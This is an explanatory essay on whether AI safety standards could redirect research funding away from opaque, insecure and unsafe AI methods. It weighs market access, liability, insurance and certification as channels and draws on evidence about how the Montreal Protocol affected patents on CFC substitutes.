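# Whether adopting AI safety standards shifts research funding away from opaque, insecure and unsafe methods

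## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

AI safety standards are documented rules for how developers should build, test or manage artificial intelligence so that it does less harm. Their most obvious use is to make products on the market safer. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, a report from the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford, suggested that they might also shift AI research funding. Once developers adopt standards for explainability, security and safe failure, funding might move away from methods that do badly by those standards, which might lower the long-term risk from AI.

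Cihon devoted one sentence to the idea. Whether it holds depends on how standards work, who has reason to adopt them, and who decides which research to fund.

### How a voluntary rule becomes binding

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) uses "standard" to mean an agreed way of doing something. Technical standards specify things like the shape of a plug, the format of a file or the procedure for a reliability test. Management standards cover how an organisation assigns responsibility and handles risk. A single firm can also set a standard without a committee, if enough of the market follows it. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running heavy computation on its graphics chips. At one point, developers of advanced AI models could hardly do without CUDA.

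Committees write most formal standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee for digital technology since 1987. It had published about 3,000 standards, including the JPEG image format, when Cihon wrote. One of its subcommittees, SC 42, works on AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, is best known for its Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards and began a series on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. In Europe, the main bodies are CEN, its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, and ETSI for telecommunications. The European Commission requests some of their work.

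None of these bodies can compel anyone to follow its standards, but the law can. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung describe two legal routes in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. American lawmakers and agencies often cite a finished private standard in a rule, which gives its contents the force of law. In the European Union, legislators commonly pass a regulation in general terms first, and the standards bodies then supply the technical detail, as with the EU's AI Act.

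Standards can also spread without new safety laws. Cihon explains that a World Trade Organization agreement on technical barriers to trade requires countries that regulate a product to build on international standards where effective and appropriate ones exist, though it does not require them to regulate. Governments also require standards when they buy products and services. A project manager at the US Department of Defense can cite a standard in a request for proposals, put it in the contract and check the supplier's work against it. Multinational companies impose standards on their contractors in much the same way, and a firm may adopt a standard because it strengthens a defence in court or lowers an insurance premium.

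### Four kinds of standard

Cihon classifies standards by why firms comply and by what the standard covers. Firms follow a network standard without supervision because everyone who adopts it benefits. For example, a telephone that can reach many others is more useful than one that reaches only its own model, so firms keep to the shared protocol. An enforced standard works only if an outside body checks compliance and penalises violations, because a firm gains by ignoring it, as a polluter saves money by leaving the damage to others. Either kind can be a product standard, which sets properties of the thing sold, or a process standard, which sets how an organisation works.

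| Type | Established example | What keeps firms to it | AI standard in draft, January 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, product | IEEE 802.11, the Wi-Fi protocol | Devices that depart from it cannot connect | IEEE P7001, levels of transparency |
| Network, process | ISO 9001, quality management | It eases contracts and supply across borders | IEEE P7003, methods against algorithmic bias |
| Enforced, product | CE marking for goods sold in the European Economic Area | National regulators punish violations | IEEE P7009, fail-safe design |
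| Enforced, process | ISO 14001, environmental management | Outside auditors certify compliance | IEEE P7005, employers' handling of data |

Cihon classifies the draft AI transparency standard as "network" and the draft fail-safe standard as "enforced", but he does not spell out what this implies for the funding claim. A common scale for measuring transparency is useful to anyone who has to compare systems, so it may well spread on its own. But a developer whose best method is opaque has no reason of its own to seek a high score on that scale. The transparency standard could therefore spread very widely without putting any pressure on opaque methods.

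### The sentence of 2019

The funding claim appears in a passage on what standards should contain. Cihon lists standards that support security and robustness, standards that make algorithmic decisions easier to explain and less biased, and standards that ensure systems fail safely. He writes that each of these "could also reduce long-term risks if their adoption shifts funding away from opaque ...".

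Cihon assumes that standards will be adopted and says only that risk could fall if research funding shifts away from opaque, insecure and unsafe methods. He offers no data. He says a later part of the report will develop the claims in this passage, but that part covers safety checklists, capability measures and laboratory culture, and funding does not come up again. The announcement from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute that then housed the Center, gives the goals of standards as trust between states and laboratories, a steady focus on safety and partial openness. It does not mention research funding either. It seems fair to treat the sentence as a hypothesis that Cihon mentioned in passing.

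Cihon's sentence has one footnote, which cites *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019), a two-page comment on the split between researchers who study present problems such as privacy and bias and those who worry about AI with broad superhuman abilities. According to its abstract, the research directions, policies and collaborations people choose now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. This supports the general idea behind Cihon's sentence, that it matters early on which methods attract work, but it is not evidence that a standard can change which methods do.

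The three adjectives match the three kinds of standard, and each picks out a different fault:

- An *opaque* method yields systems whose outputs nobody can trace to reasons that a person could check. A deep neural network that scores loan applications turns an applicant's details into a number by way of millions of learned weights, and the bank cannot reconstruct why it refused.
- An *insecure* method leaves the system open to attack, theft or manipulation. An image classifier is insecure in this sense if its developers trained it with no defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the system misreads them.
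- An *unsafe* method gives no assurance that the system fails without serious harm. A robot controller that learned by trial and error, and has no fallback for the day its sensors fail, is an example. The drafters of P7009 wanted procedures for measuring, testing and certifying exactly this ability to fail safely.

A method can be opaque, insecure or unsafe without having the other two faults. If a bank replaced its neural network with a short list of readable rules, the system would be transparent, but it would become insecure once applicants learned the thresholds and adjusted their answers. An opaque network can safely steer a robot arm if a switch cuts the power whenever a person steps close. Funding might therefore move from opaque methods to insecure ones, and a standard that addresses one fault can't be assumed to address all three.

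Readers may also confuse an opaque method with a secretive developer. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. A disclosure rule could end that secrecy, but it would not make the networks themselves easier to interpret.

### Who pays for AI research

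A standard can shift research funding only if it influences the people who control that funding. Funding here means every resource that goes into research, including salaries and computing power inside companies. Grant committees review very little of it.

Stanford HAI put global corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, up 129.9% from 2024. The figure includes mergers, minority stakes and share offerings, so a good part of it changed the ownership of firms and paid for no research. Private investment, such as venture capital and private equity, made up $344.7 billion. Of this, $143.2 billion went to a category that combines AI infrastructure, models, research and governance, and Stanford HAI cautions against reading that total as a measure of any one of them. Investment was also concentrated, with 28 deals in 2025 exceeding $1 billion each and the United States receiving $285.9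 billion of the private total, about 23 times as much as China.

The most recent figures for spending inside a company come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the maker of the Claude models filed on October 26 before a planned sale of shares. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. Some of that computing serves paying customers, so the research share is smaller. The company has raised $141.1 billion since its founding. Its spending therefore comes partly from investors' money, and adding investment and spending together would count some money twice.

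Public funding is harder to estimate. The investment totals above exclude state-backed funding, and the only large estimate Stanford HAI gives alongside them is for China, where government guidance funds invested about $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023. These funds seek a financial return as well as serving state priorities, so even this figure is a poor guide to research grants. The corporate totals also exclude philanthropy, which pays for some work on AI governance. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for instance, funded Cihon's report.

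Companies dominate the field's output as well as its funding. They produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 on their own, while universities produced one on their own. The list is curated, and it is weak evidence about small-scale academic work on interpretability or security. But for the most capable systems, the executives who allocate staff and computing power, and their investors, would have to shift the funding. Conditions on university grants would hardly affect them.

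### Four links

Cihon's sentence compresses a chain of causes, and each link can fail on its own.

*Adoption.* Developers with research budgets large enough to matter must adopt the standard. Market incentives favor the adoption of network standards. Enforced standards need pressure from a regulator, a customer or the public, and Cihon doubted that a safety standard for basic research would emerge without a concerted effort. Adoption is the easiest link to measure, but wide adoption doesn't guarantee that a standard achieves its aim. ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, at a cost that could exceed $100,000 per facility, yet Cihon concedes that it has not solved the larger environmental problems.

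For the claim to hold, the standard must change how much a funder expects to gain from one method compared with another. Suppose a company expects a profit of 100 from an opaque method and 60 from one that people can inspect. If it can satisfy the standard by spending 10 on documentation, the opaque method still leads by 90 to 60, so the company keeps funding it. The inspectable method becomes more profitable only if the standard costs the opaque method over 40 more than its rival, through lost sales, penalties or a ban. A funder that divides its money among several methods might move some of it in response to a smaller penalty. In both cases, the penalty needed depends on the size of the opaque method's technical advantage, and a standard that every method can meet with the same forms does not put the opaque method at a disadvantage.

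For the claim to hold, funders must respond to the standards by moving money from opaque methods to safer ones. A company could instead pay for audits and leave its research programme unchanged, withdraw a product from the market where the rule applies, or lobby for an exemption. A venture fund could leave AI for another industry, which would reduce funding for opaque methods without increasing it for safer ones.

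Finally, the shift in funding must lower long-term risk. This requires that the methods losing money are the ones that would have led to serious long-term danger, and that the methods gaining it don't bring a comparable danger of their own. The claim assumes that an opaque loan-scoring model today resembles an uncontrollable system decades from now. That assumption may be reasonable, but the footnote to Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh does not establish it.

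### What would count as a shift

A shift in funding can mean three different changes, so people could disagree about whether one had happened even if they had perfect accounts of every research budget. For example, a field might spend $10 million on safer methods and $90 million on opaque ones.

Funding for safer research could rise, say to $15 million, while funding for opaque research grows to $185 million. Safety researchers would have more money than before, but their share of the total would fall from 10% to 7.5%. Funding would not have shifted away from opaque methods, even though announcements of new safety programmes usually report this kind of increase in the amount spent on safety.

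Safer research may gain a larger share of funding even if funding for opaque research also grows. If funding for safer research grows from $10 million to $30 million and funding for opaque research from $90 million to $120 million, the safer share rises from a tenth to a fifth. This is a shift in relative terms, although opaque research receives a third more money than before.

Research funding for the disfavoured method may fall outright, for example from $90 million to $70 million. This is the literal meaning of "away from", and it is by far the hardest condition to meet in a field that is growing quickly. Total corporate AI investment grew so fast that if opaque methods had received 90% of it in 2024, their share would have had to drop to about 39% in 2025 just for their funding to stay the same.

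Cihon also predicts, in the same part of his report, that international standards will make AI systems more efficient to deploy, and that this efficiency will draw more resources into research and development. If he is right, adoption could increase funding for both safer and opaque methods rather than shift it from one to the other. A count of safety papers or grants would miss any increase for opaque methods. Attributing a change in funding shares to a standard would also require a control group of comparable firms or fields that the standard did not affect. Funding moves between methods for many reasons, and the most common is probably that another method has started to work better.

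## Through which channels could a standard move research money?

A standard moves research money only if it changes what funders expect to earn from one method relative to another. Economists call the theory of how expected returns affect which research gets done *directed technical change*.

### Prices, markets and past research

The theory started with the cost of inputs. John Hicks held that when a factor of production such as labour becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. The Breakthrough Institute's essay *Without Government the Market Fails and Fails Badly* names Charles Kennedy, Paul Samuelson and Edmund Phelps among those who took up the question in the 1960s. In *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2001) rebuilt their models with newer tools and found that market size also affects what gets invented, because an invention that many people can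 use earns more than one that few can use, even at the same price per sale.

High prices can draw research toward scarce factors, while market size draws it toward abundant ones. The strength of each effect depends on how easily one factor can replace the other, according to *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002). A rule on AI could change both price and market size. Suppose hospitals may buy only diagnostic systems whose reasoning a doctor can check. The few firms that sell such systems could charge more and would have more customers, so research on checkable systems would pay better. But if these systems read scans much worse than opaque ones, hospitals may go back to relying on radiologists alone, which would reduce total demand for diagnostic AI.

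Past research also influences what gets researched next. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can produce goods with clean or dirty inputs. In the model, scientists build on earlier work and choose whichever technology offers the higher profit. If the dirty technology starts ahead, they keep improving it, and the gap widens. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion) finds a similar effect in the car industry, where a firm's past innovation influences whether it goes on to patent clean or dirty engines. Deep learning has this kind of lead. Its engineers are already trained, its software is written, and chip makers design their products around it, so the next experiment with a neural network costs less than the first serious experiment with a rival.

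The same mechanism means a standard might have a lasting influence. In the 2012 model, temporary taxes and subsidies are enough when the clean input can readily replace the dirty one, because the clean technology eventually attracts research without help. Delay is costly because the dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime. Acemoglu and colleagues also conclude that the best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies rather than relying on the tax alone. A standard that penalises opaque methods resembles the tax, but it does not fund the alternative. That money would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from grants with conditions attached.

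### The Porter hypothesis

In the theory so far, regulation is a cost that redirects research as a side effect. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued in the 1990s that this cost may be smaller than it looks, because well-designed environmental rules push firms to innovate. Economists distinguish a weak form of his hypothesis, in which regulation stimulates some innovation, typically in ways of meeting the rule, from a strong form, in which this innovation often more than covers the cost of compliance, leaving the firm more competitive than before.

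The weak form is easy to accept but gives little support to Cihon's claim. A company that invents a faster way to document its neural networks has innovated in response to a standard, but it may spend as much on neural networks as before. The strong form would support the claim much more. If developers profited from switching to inspectable methods, a standard would only need to prompt the switch, and nobody would have to enforce it afterwards. Critics usually object that a profit-seeking firm should have found such gains without being forced. Supporters reply that managers overlook opportunities outside their routine, or that a change can be profitable when the whole industry makes it but ruin a firm that makes it alone.

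### An illustrative laboratory

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much the design of a standard matters. A laboratory has 100 units to divide between an opaque method, O, and a transparent method, S. It spends x on O and the rest on S, and chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

A√x + B√(100 − x)

A and B measure how much the laboratory expects to earn from progress on O and on S. The square roots express diminishing returns, since we learn more from the first experiment on any method than from the hundredth. The laboratory does best when one more unit of money would earn the same on either method, which means A/(2√x) = B/(2√(100 − x)). Rearranging gives x/(100 − x) = (A/B)², so the laboratory splits its money between O and S in the ratio A² to B².

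| Situation | A | B | Spent on O | Spent on S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 2 | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Standard closes 40% of O's market | 1.2 | 1 | 59 | 41 |
| Same standard, enforced one time in four | 1.8 | 1 | 76 | 24 |
| O can comply through paperwork costing 10 units | 2 | 1 | 72 | 18 |

Closing 40% of the market for O doubles the money for S. A quarter of the enforcement produces only about a sixth of that shift, because the ratio of O's funding to S's depends on the square of the share of O's market that stays open. Fixed-price paperwork leaves that ratio at four to one and takes money from both methods to pay auditors.

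With full enforcement, the laboratory does better paying up to 51 of its 100 units in fees for that paperwork than losing 40% of the market for O. With enforcement one time in four, it would still pay up to 15. A drafting committee that lets developers document a method instead of changing it should therefore expect them to choose documentation, even when it is expensive.

Even with full enforcement, a budget increase of about 36% would keep spending on O at its original 80 units. But some of the effect can outlast the rule. If the extra research on S raises B to 1.2 and the government then repeals the standard, the split moves back only to 74/26 rather than the original 80/20.

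The formula simplifies by assuming that the laboratory knows A and B, that progress on one method does not help the other, and that the budget cannot go to a different industry. It is still useful for comparing the channels below, since each must lower A, raise B or change the laboratory's beliefs about A or B.

### Market access and public procurement

The most direct channel is a rule that keeps non-compliant products off a market. Executives who decide what to build next move research money in response to the sales they expect to lose. For the rule to have this effect, the closed market must account for a large part of the company's sales, the opaque method itself must fail the test, and the company must find it hard to sell one version where the rule applies and another elsewhere. If the method passes, the case belongs in the paperwork row of the table. The last condition is doubtful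 for software, because a developer can switch off a feature for European users in an afternoon without changing its research plans, although maintaining two separately trained models would cost much more.

Public procurement works through officials who write contracts. If a government that buys a tenth of what O sells stops buying it, A falls from 2 to 1.8. That moves the laboratory to 76/24, no further than the badly enforced rule did. So an ordinary government customer is unlikely to redirect a large developer on its own, though it may matter a great deal to a small supplier that depends on public contracts.

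Governments have more influence when they are the first big customer for a technology. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, recalls that the choice of light-water reactors for nuclear submarines led private companies to pursue the same design for civilian power, although heavy-water reactors initially cost less to run and were probably safer. In that case, procurement moved research toward what suited a submarine. A purchasing standard would shift money toward transparent AI only if the officials who write it value transparency more than the things an opaque system does better.

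### Liability and Gans's two research paths

Liability affects the research budget through managers and investors who expect to pay for harm, and who may follow a standard to strengthen their defence in court. Gans's working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research compares how well liability steers research with how well a ban or a tax does.

Gans imagines two competing technologies and a fixed pool of scientists who can work on either. Each additional scientist makes an advance in a technology more likely, but by less than the one before. The two technologies suit different sectors of the economy. Either may turn out to be harmful, and people can find out only by using it. In the first of two periods, scientists split evenly because nothing distinguishes the technologies. If only one advances, more than half of the scientists work on it in the second period, even though they can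 switch freely, because the leader can earn more than a rival that will at best catch up.

The central assumption is that the harm is greater than the value of one advance but smaller than the value of two. As an invented example, say each advance is worth 10 per unit of use and a harmful technology does 15 in damage. After one advance, the technology produces a net loss of 5 for society and should stay off the market. After two advances, it produces a net gain of 5.

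Suppose the leading technology has proved harmful and the other has not yet advanced, so nobody knows whether it is harmful too. Another advance on the harmful one would bring a gain of 5, while a first advance on the untested one would bring 10 minus 15 times the probability that it is harmful. If that probability is above one third, a planner who cares only about social welfare puts more than half of the scientists on the technology known to be harmful. Gans calls this doubling down. It contradicts the intuition behind Cihon's sentence, that researchers should leave a method once people know what is wrong with it.

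Gans then compares four ways to intervene once harm has come to light:

- A *ban on research* sends every scientist to the other path, provided that path is not known to be harmful. But firms may go on using the harmful technology in its existing form. This comes last in his ranking.
- A *ban on use* moves the scientists in the same way, because nobody can profit from improving a product that nobody may use. It also takes the existing product off the market, and so does better than the research ban.
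- A *tax equal to the known harm* makes the technology unprofitable for now but lets it return if it improves enough. Some scientists may therefore stay. The tax is at least as good as a ban on use, with one defect. It falls only on harm that has already come to light, so the untested technology escapes it and attracts too many scientists.
- *Liability after the fact* corrects part of that defect. Users of the untested technology know that they will have to pay if it turns out to be harmful, and they take this into account in advance. Gans finds liability at least as good as the tax in every case he considers.

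The two bans move the most research money, but they rank as the worst policies in this model. An enforced standard that opaque methods cannot meet is in effect a ban on using them. If research then moves entirely to inspectable methods, the shift Cihon describes will have happened, but society may have lost a technology that further research would have made worth having.

Liability loses its advantage when firms cannot pay for all the damage they cause. In the invented figures, an untested technology with one advance produces a surplus of 10 and possible damage of 15, so a third of the damage goes unpaid and the technology looks better than it is. Courts also have to trace the harm to its source, and Gans admits that assuming they can impose liability at all is relatively optimistic. The most important limit is the size of the harm. If it exceeds the value of both advances, no amount of further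 research makes the harmful technology worth using, and the case for bans becomes stronger. Cihon was concerned with long-term risks from advanced AI, which may well be this large, and damages could not be collected if a catastrophe destroyed the courts. The model's case for liability is therefore much clearer for a faulty loan-scoring system than for the dangers that motivated the claim.

Gans's fixed pool of scientists also leaves out funders who respond to a rule by taking their money out of AI.

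In their Brookings Institution essay *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out that an inventor captures only part of the benefit of a breakthrough, so a firm that must pay for all of the harm will do too little research. Without liability, firms race to market because they keep the gains and leave the damage to others. But liability can also push a firm from a model with known harms to one that is less useful and still potentially dangerous. They would restrict development in advance only for "specific, foreseeable, and preventable harms". A test of whether a robot stops when its sensors fail could meet that description, but a general requirement that AI be explainable probably could not.

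### Insurance

Insurance can turn a possible lawsuit years from now into a premium due this year, which a finance director is less likely to ignore. If the premium depends on how a system works, the developer has a reason to change methods. Insurers can use standards for this purpose by making coverage conditional on meeting them.

Insurance also weakens caution, since the insured firm no longer bears the full loss. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect, and applies the answer to frontier AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he states that the company did not fund the research. In his examples of success, car insurers jointly paid for an institute that develops safety technology and rates vehicles' crash safety, and American Nuclear Insurers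 employs engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find. He also acknowledges failures, in which insurers encouraged box-ticking or helped clients hide damaging information.

The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that a firm may be too poor to pay for the harm it causes and so has too little reason to prevent it. Trout judged that the largest technology companies could easily pay a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, but was uncertain whether start-ups could. Although he had expected inability to pay to be the main problem in frontier AI, he found larger distortions in the race for market share and in the economics of safety research. Safety discoveries are expensive to make and competitors can then copy them, so each developer has an incentive to wait for somebody else to pay.

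One insurer covering all the main developers would not have this problem, because it would benefit whichever developer's losses the discovery reduced. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. He expects a mutual to support methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents, tests for dangerous capabilities and possibly mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do.

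Trout doubts that insurers would pay for exploratory work on new ways of building general AI. An insurer loses money when the products it covers cause harm, and research unrelated to those products doesn't reduce those losses. This seriously limits the claim that standards shift funding away from opaque methods, because most of the work that Trout expects insurers to support would make existing opaque systems safer or easier to inspect. That work may be very valuable, but it could also lower the cost of insuring opaque systems and so make them a better investment. In the illustrative laboratory, the insurer would be raising A. Research that could produce a replacement for opaque methods would still need another funder.

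Insurers also might not take on the largest risks. Trout notes that they tend to leave the market when a catastrophic risk is new. Affordable terrorism cover disappeared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and no insurer covered the first nuclear power plants until the government intervened. He therefore recommends requiring developers to have cover for catastrophic accidents from a specialised insurer, and banning them from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Clear and strict liability would also help, because the insurer would gain less from hiring lawyers and more from preventing accidents. He does not expect the arrangement to appear without such a law.

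### Certificates that buyers can read

Certification works through customers. If buyers can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one, the safe developer can't charge more for its system and has little reason to pay for the research. In the studies Trout reviews, firms generally take less care when customers are less able to judge a product's safety. A credible certificate lets a developer recover what it spent on the research. If it raised the return on S from 1 to 1.2, the illustrative laboratory would move from 80/20 to 74/26 without any penalty on O.

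Buyers have to trust the certifier. Insurers have an advantage because an insurer that vouches for a bad system pays for the mistake. Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups already offer cover for AI products, but Trout found that this cover extended only to small and medium-sized accidents that affect the customer.

The restriction points to a more general weakness of certification. It works poorly against risks that fall mostly on third parties, even if every buyer understands the certificate perfectly. A hospital may pay extra for a system whose reasoning its doctors can follow, because the hospital benefits, but it has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that the developer's next model harms strangers. Certification can thus direct money toward qualities that customers want for themselves, sometimes including transparency.

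### Rules that people expect

Research takes years, so investors and research directors must guess which rules will apply when a product is ready. A standard can therefore affect their choices before any law requires it. If the laboratory in the example thinks there is a 25% chance that a future government will close 40% of O's market, it divides its money 76/24 today, just as it would under a current rule enforced a quarter of the time.

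The expectation has to be credible, and governments have reasons to change their minds. Gans notes that in his model, a government that bans a harmful technology will want to lift the ban if the technology improves enough to be worth using. Scientists who foresee this may keep working on it despite the ban. He avoids the problem by assuming that the government keeps its word.

Funders also have to predict correctly which methods a rule will disfavour. Bryan and Teodoridis note that the European Commission's first proposal for the AI Act, from 2021, was more than 100 pages long but did not contain the words "large language model". A company planning its research around that draft would have prepared for the wrong technology. Vague expectations of "more regulation" are even less likely to redirect research towards transparent methods, because they discourage investment in every method and give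 funders no reason to prefer transparent ones.

### Competitors who cut corners

Some developers may want to spend more on safer methods but hold back because a rival would overtake them. In this channel, the heads of the leading companies move the money, and a common standard lets them do what they already think is right. Trout argues that competition produces research on faults that customers notice, such as chatbots making things up, but does much less to prevent rare catastrophes, because preventing one wins few customers. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research should have more priority. This is fairly weak evidence of a market failure, because experts often want more research in their own field, but it fits his argument.

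A standard provides relief only if it binds every competitor that matters, including those abroad, and if somebody checks compliance. The American nuclear industry managed this after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin them all and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and grade their owners. The industry's mutual insurer required membership for cover and began using the inspections to help set premiums. A federal regulator could also revoke a licence, and the scholars Trout draws on believe that the threat of stricter regulation helped keep the system working.

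Weaker competition may not always lead to more responsible research. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which firms care about both profit and morality. Fierce competition makes it harder for a scrupulous firm to win customers, but it also keeps profits low, so the firm gives up less by behaving well. Firms in a protected industry with high profits are more tempted to use the more lucrative method. The nuclear case is further limited as a precedent for Cihon's claim because the institute's inspections and recommendations concerned how well owners ran the reactors they already had. AI developers who no longer feared being undercut might likewise spend the money on operating opaque systems more carefully.

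## Did environmental limits redirect research in chemicals, power and cars?

Pollution rules are a good test of whether limiting one technology moves research to another, because many have been in force for decades and patent records show what companies worked on before and after they took effect. The clearest case is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that damage the ozone layer.

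### The treaty and the dispute about it

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Because they were cheap and did not catch fire or poison people, manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans, and to clean microchips. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could break down the stratospheric ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

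At Montreal, high-income countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs by 1989 and halve it by 1998. Amendments in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 replaced the cut with a ban and added more chemicals. The treaty's members also restricted trade in these substances with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban trade in products made with them. A company therefore gained little by moving production to a country outside the treaty, and it knew that its competitors faced the same limits. Within a decade, CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80%.

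That fall doesn't prove that the treaty caused any research. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed that the treaty set off a huge effort to find substitutes, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein claimed that American manufacturers had already started switching to safe alternatives. If Sunstein is right, the treaty came after the research and did little to steer it.

### Counting patents and articles

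*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) was the first quantitative attempt to settle the dispute. Dugoua listed 14 molecules that experts of the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. These molecules are chemically close to CFCs. For example, replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen produces the candidate HCFC-22, and replacing both produces another, HFC-32.

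Dugoua searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every known name of each molecule, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mention at least one of the molecules. The yearly counts are low and almost flat until 1987, then climb steeply.

Chemical research might have grown in those years anyway, so she needed a control group. She chose hazardous air pollutants, a legal category that includes benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses many of them in similar ways to the CFC substitutes, but they have no connection to the ozone layer.

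Her main method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the group the rule affected. If patents on the average substitute rose by 20 a year and patents on the average pollutant by 2, the estimated effect would be 18 a year. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the treaty. To make this plausible, Dugoua used the 28 pollutants whose trends before 1987 were closest to the substitutes' trend.

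This method is flawed because it counts a patent once for every substitute it mentions, and about 40% of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 molecules as one and applied the *synthetic control method*, which compares them with a mix of pollutants weighted to resemble the substitutes before the treaty. What later happened to the mix provides an estimate of what would have happened to the substitutes without a treaty.

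| Method | Patents, 1988–1992 | Articles, 1988–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences, per molecule | 21 more a year, a rise of almost 400% | 13 more a year, a rise of over 500% |
| Synthetic control, all 14 together | 84 more a year, a rise of about 135% | 49 more a year, a rise of about 177% |

The lower figures are safer to rely on because they count each document once. By those figures, research output on the substitutes still more than doubled. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025), the version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, keeps the conclusion that the treaty increased research. The journal accepted it three days after the date on the manuscript that contains the figures above.

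Both comparisons depend on Dugoua's choices. She selected the 28 pollutants for their matching trends, so the match is not independent evidence that they are a good control group. An earlier version of the study, *International Environmental Agreements and Directed Technological Change* (Dugoua 2018), shows that one chemical used to make dyes accounted for 38% to 61% of the synthetic mix for patents, depending on the specification, so an unusual few years in dye research could have distorted the result. As a check, she ran the same procedure on each of 168 pollutants as though the treaty had covered it. None showed as sharp a break after 1987 as the substitutes did.

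In 1990, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission standards for the pollutants, and the agency published its timetable in 1993. Dugoua ended the main comparison in 1992 for patents, and in 1995 for articles because they take longer to appear.

Companies hold more than 96% of the patents on the substitutes. The treaty therefore influenced research at companies, which also do most of the work on advanced AI. But Dugoua counted documents and did not have the companies' research budgets. The count includes patents that only adapt a substitute to an existing product, such as an asthma inhaler that uses HFC-134a.

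Most of the task was adaptation. Chemists had known of these molecules for decades, and the earliest related patents date from the 1930s. But companies did not know how toxic the molecules were, how to make them cheaply in bulk or how to redesign equipment around them.

### Was it really the treaty?

The timing fits research that began after the signing. The difference-in-differences estimates become statistically significant in 1989 for patents and in 1990 for articles. Two years is fast for a patent. The economist David Popp found an average lag of 3.7 years between a change in energy prices and patents on ways to save energy. But some inventions need only a few months of work.

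The causation could also run the other way, if governments signed because the technology was ready. In Benedick's account, however, the outcome was uncertain until the last minute and depended on political accidents. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his administration and approved the agreement. Britain, the most prominent European opponent, gave up the presidency of the European Community just as countries that favoured regulation were taking over the negotiations.

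Companies might have invented substitutes earlier and kept them secret. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news outlet, reports that DuPont, then the largest CFC producer, identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The company also applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives shortly before and after the signing.

Dugoua reasons that a company with finished but unpatented inventions would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market, before a competitor could. Patenting would then have spiked in the months after September 1987. Instead, monthly patent counts rise gradually, including for DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies. Within weeks of the signing, both companies did file patents that later inventors cited heavily, and she accepts that they probably had a head start.

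The two accounts can both be true, because a company can know which replacement it wants and still have most of the research ahead of it. DuPont knew it wanted HFC-134a and had one way to make it, but patents on the molecule rose from about one a year before the treaty to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990.

The history of the early research programmes also supports Benedick. Some manufacturers began looking for substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981, because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of further regulation. American industry had blocked a proposal to freeze other uses of CFCs, and the new administration opposed regulation in general. The companies already knew about the possible harm to the ozone layer, but that was not enough to make them keep funding the research without the prospect of a rule.

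Consumers may also have contributed to the rise in patents. Scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in 1985 and attributed it to CFCs in March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed. Pictures of the ozone hole became famous. To separate consumers' influence from the treaty's, Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, used companies' requests to the EPA for permission to use each substitute. She identified six molecules with uses that ordinary customers never see, such as industrial chillers and rigid foam. She plots these six separately, and patents on most of them also rise sharply after 1987.

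This makes it unlikely that shoppers drove the research, but public alarm could still have influenced it through politicians. Dugoua thinks the discovery probably contributed to the stricter amendments of 1990 and 1992. Her estimates cover those amendments and the national laws that followed, so they measure the effect of a rule that governments kept tightening. A standard that stays as weak as the original 1987 text might achieve much less.

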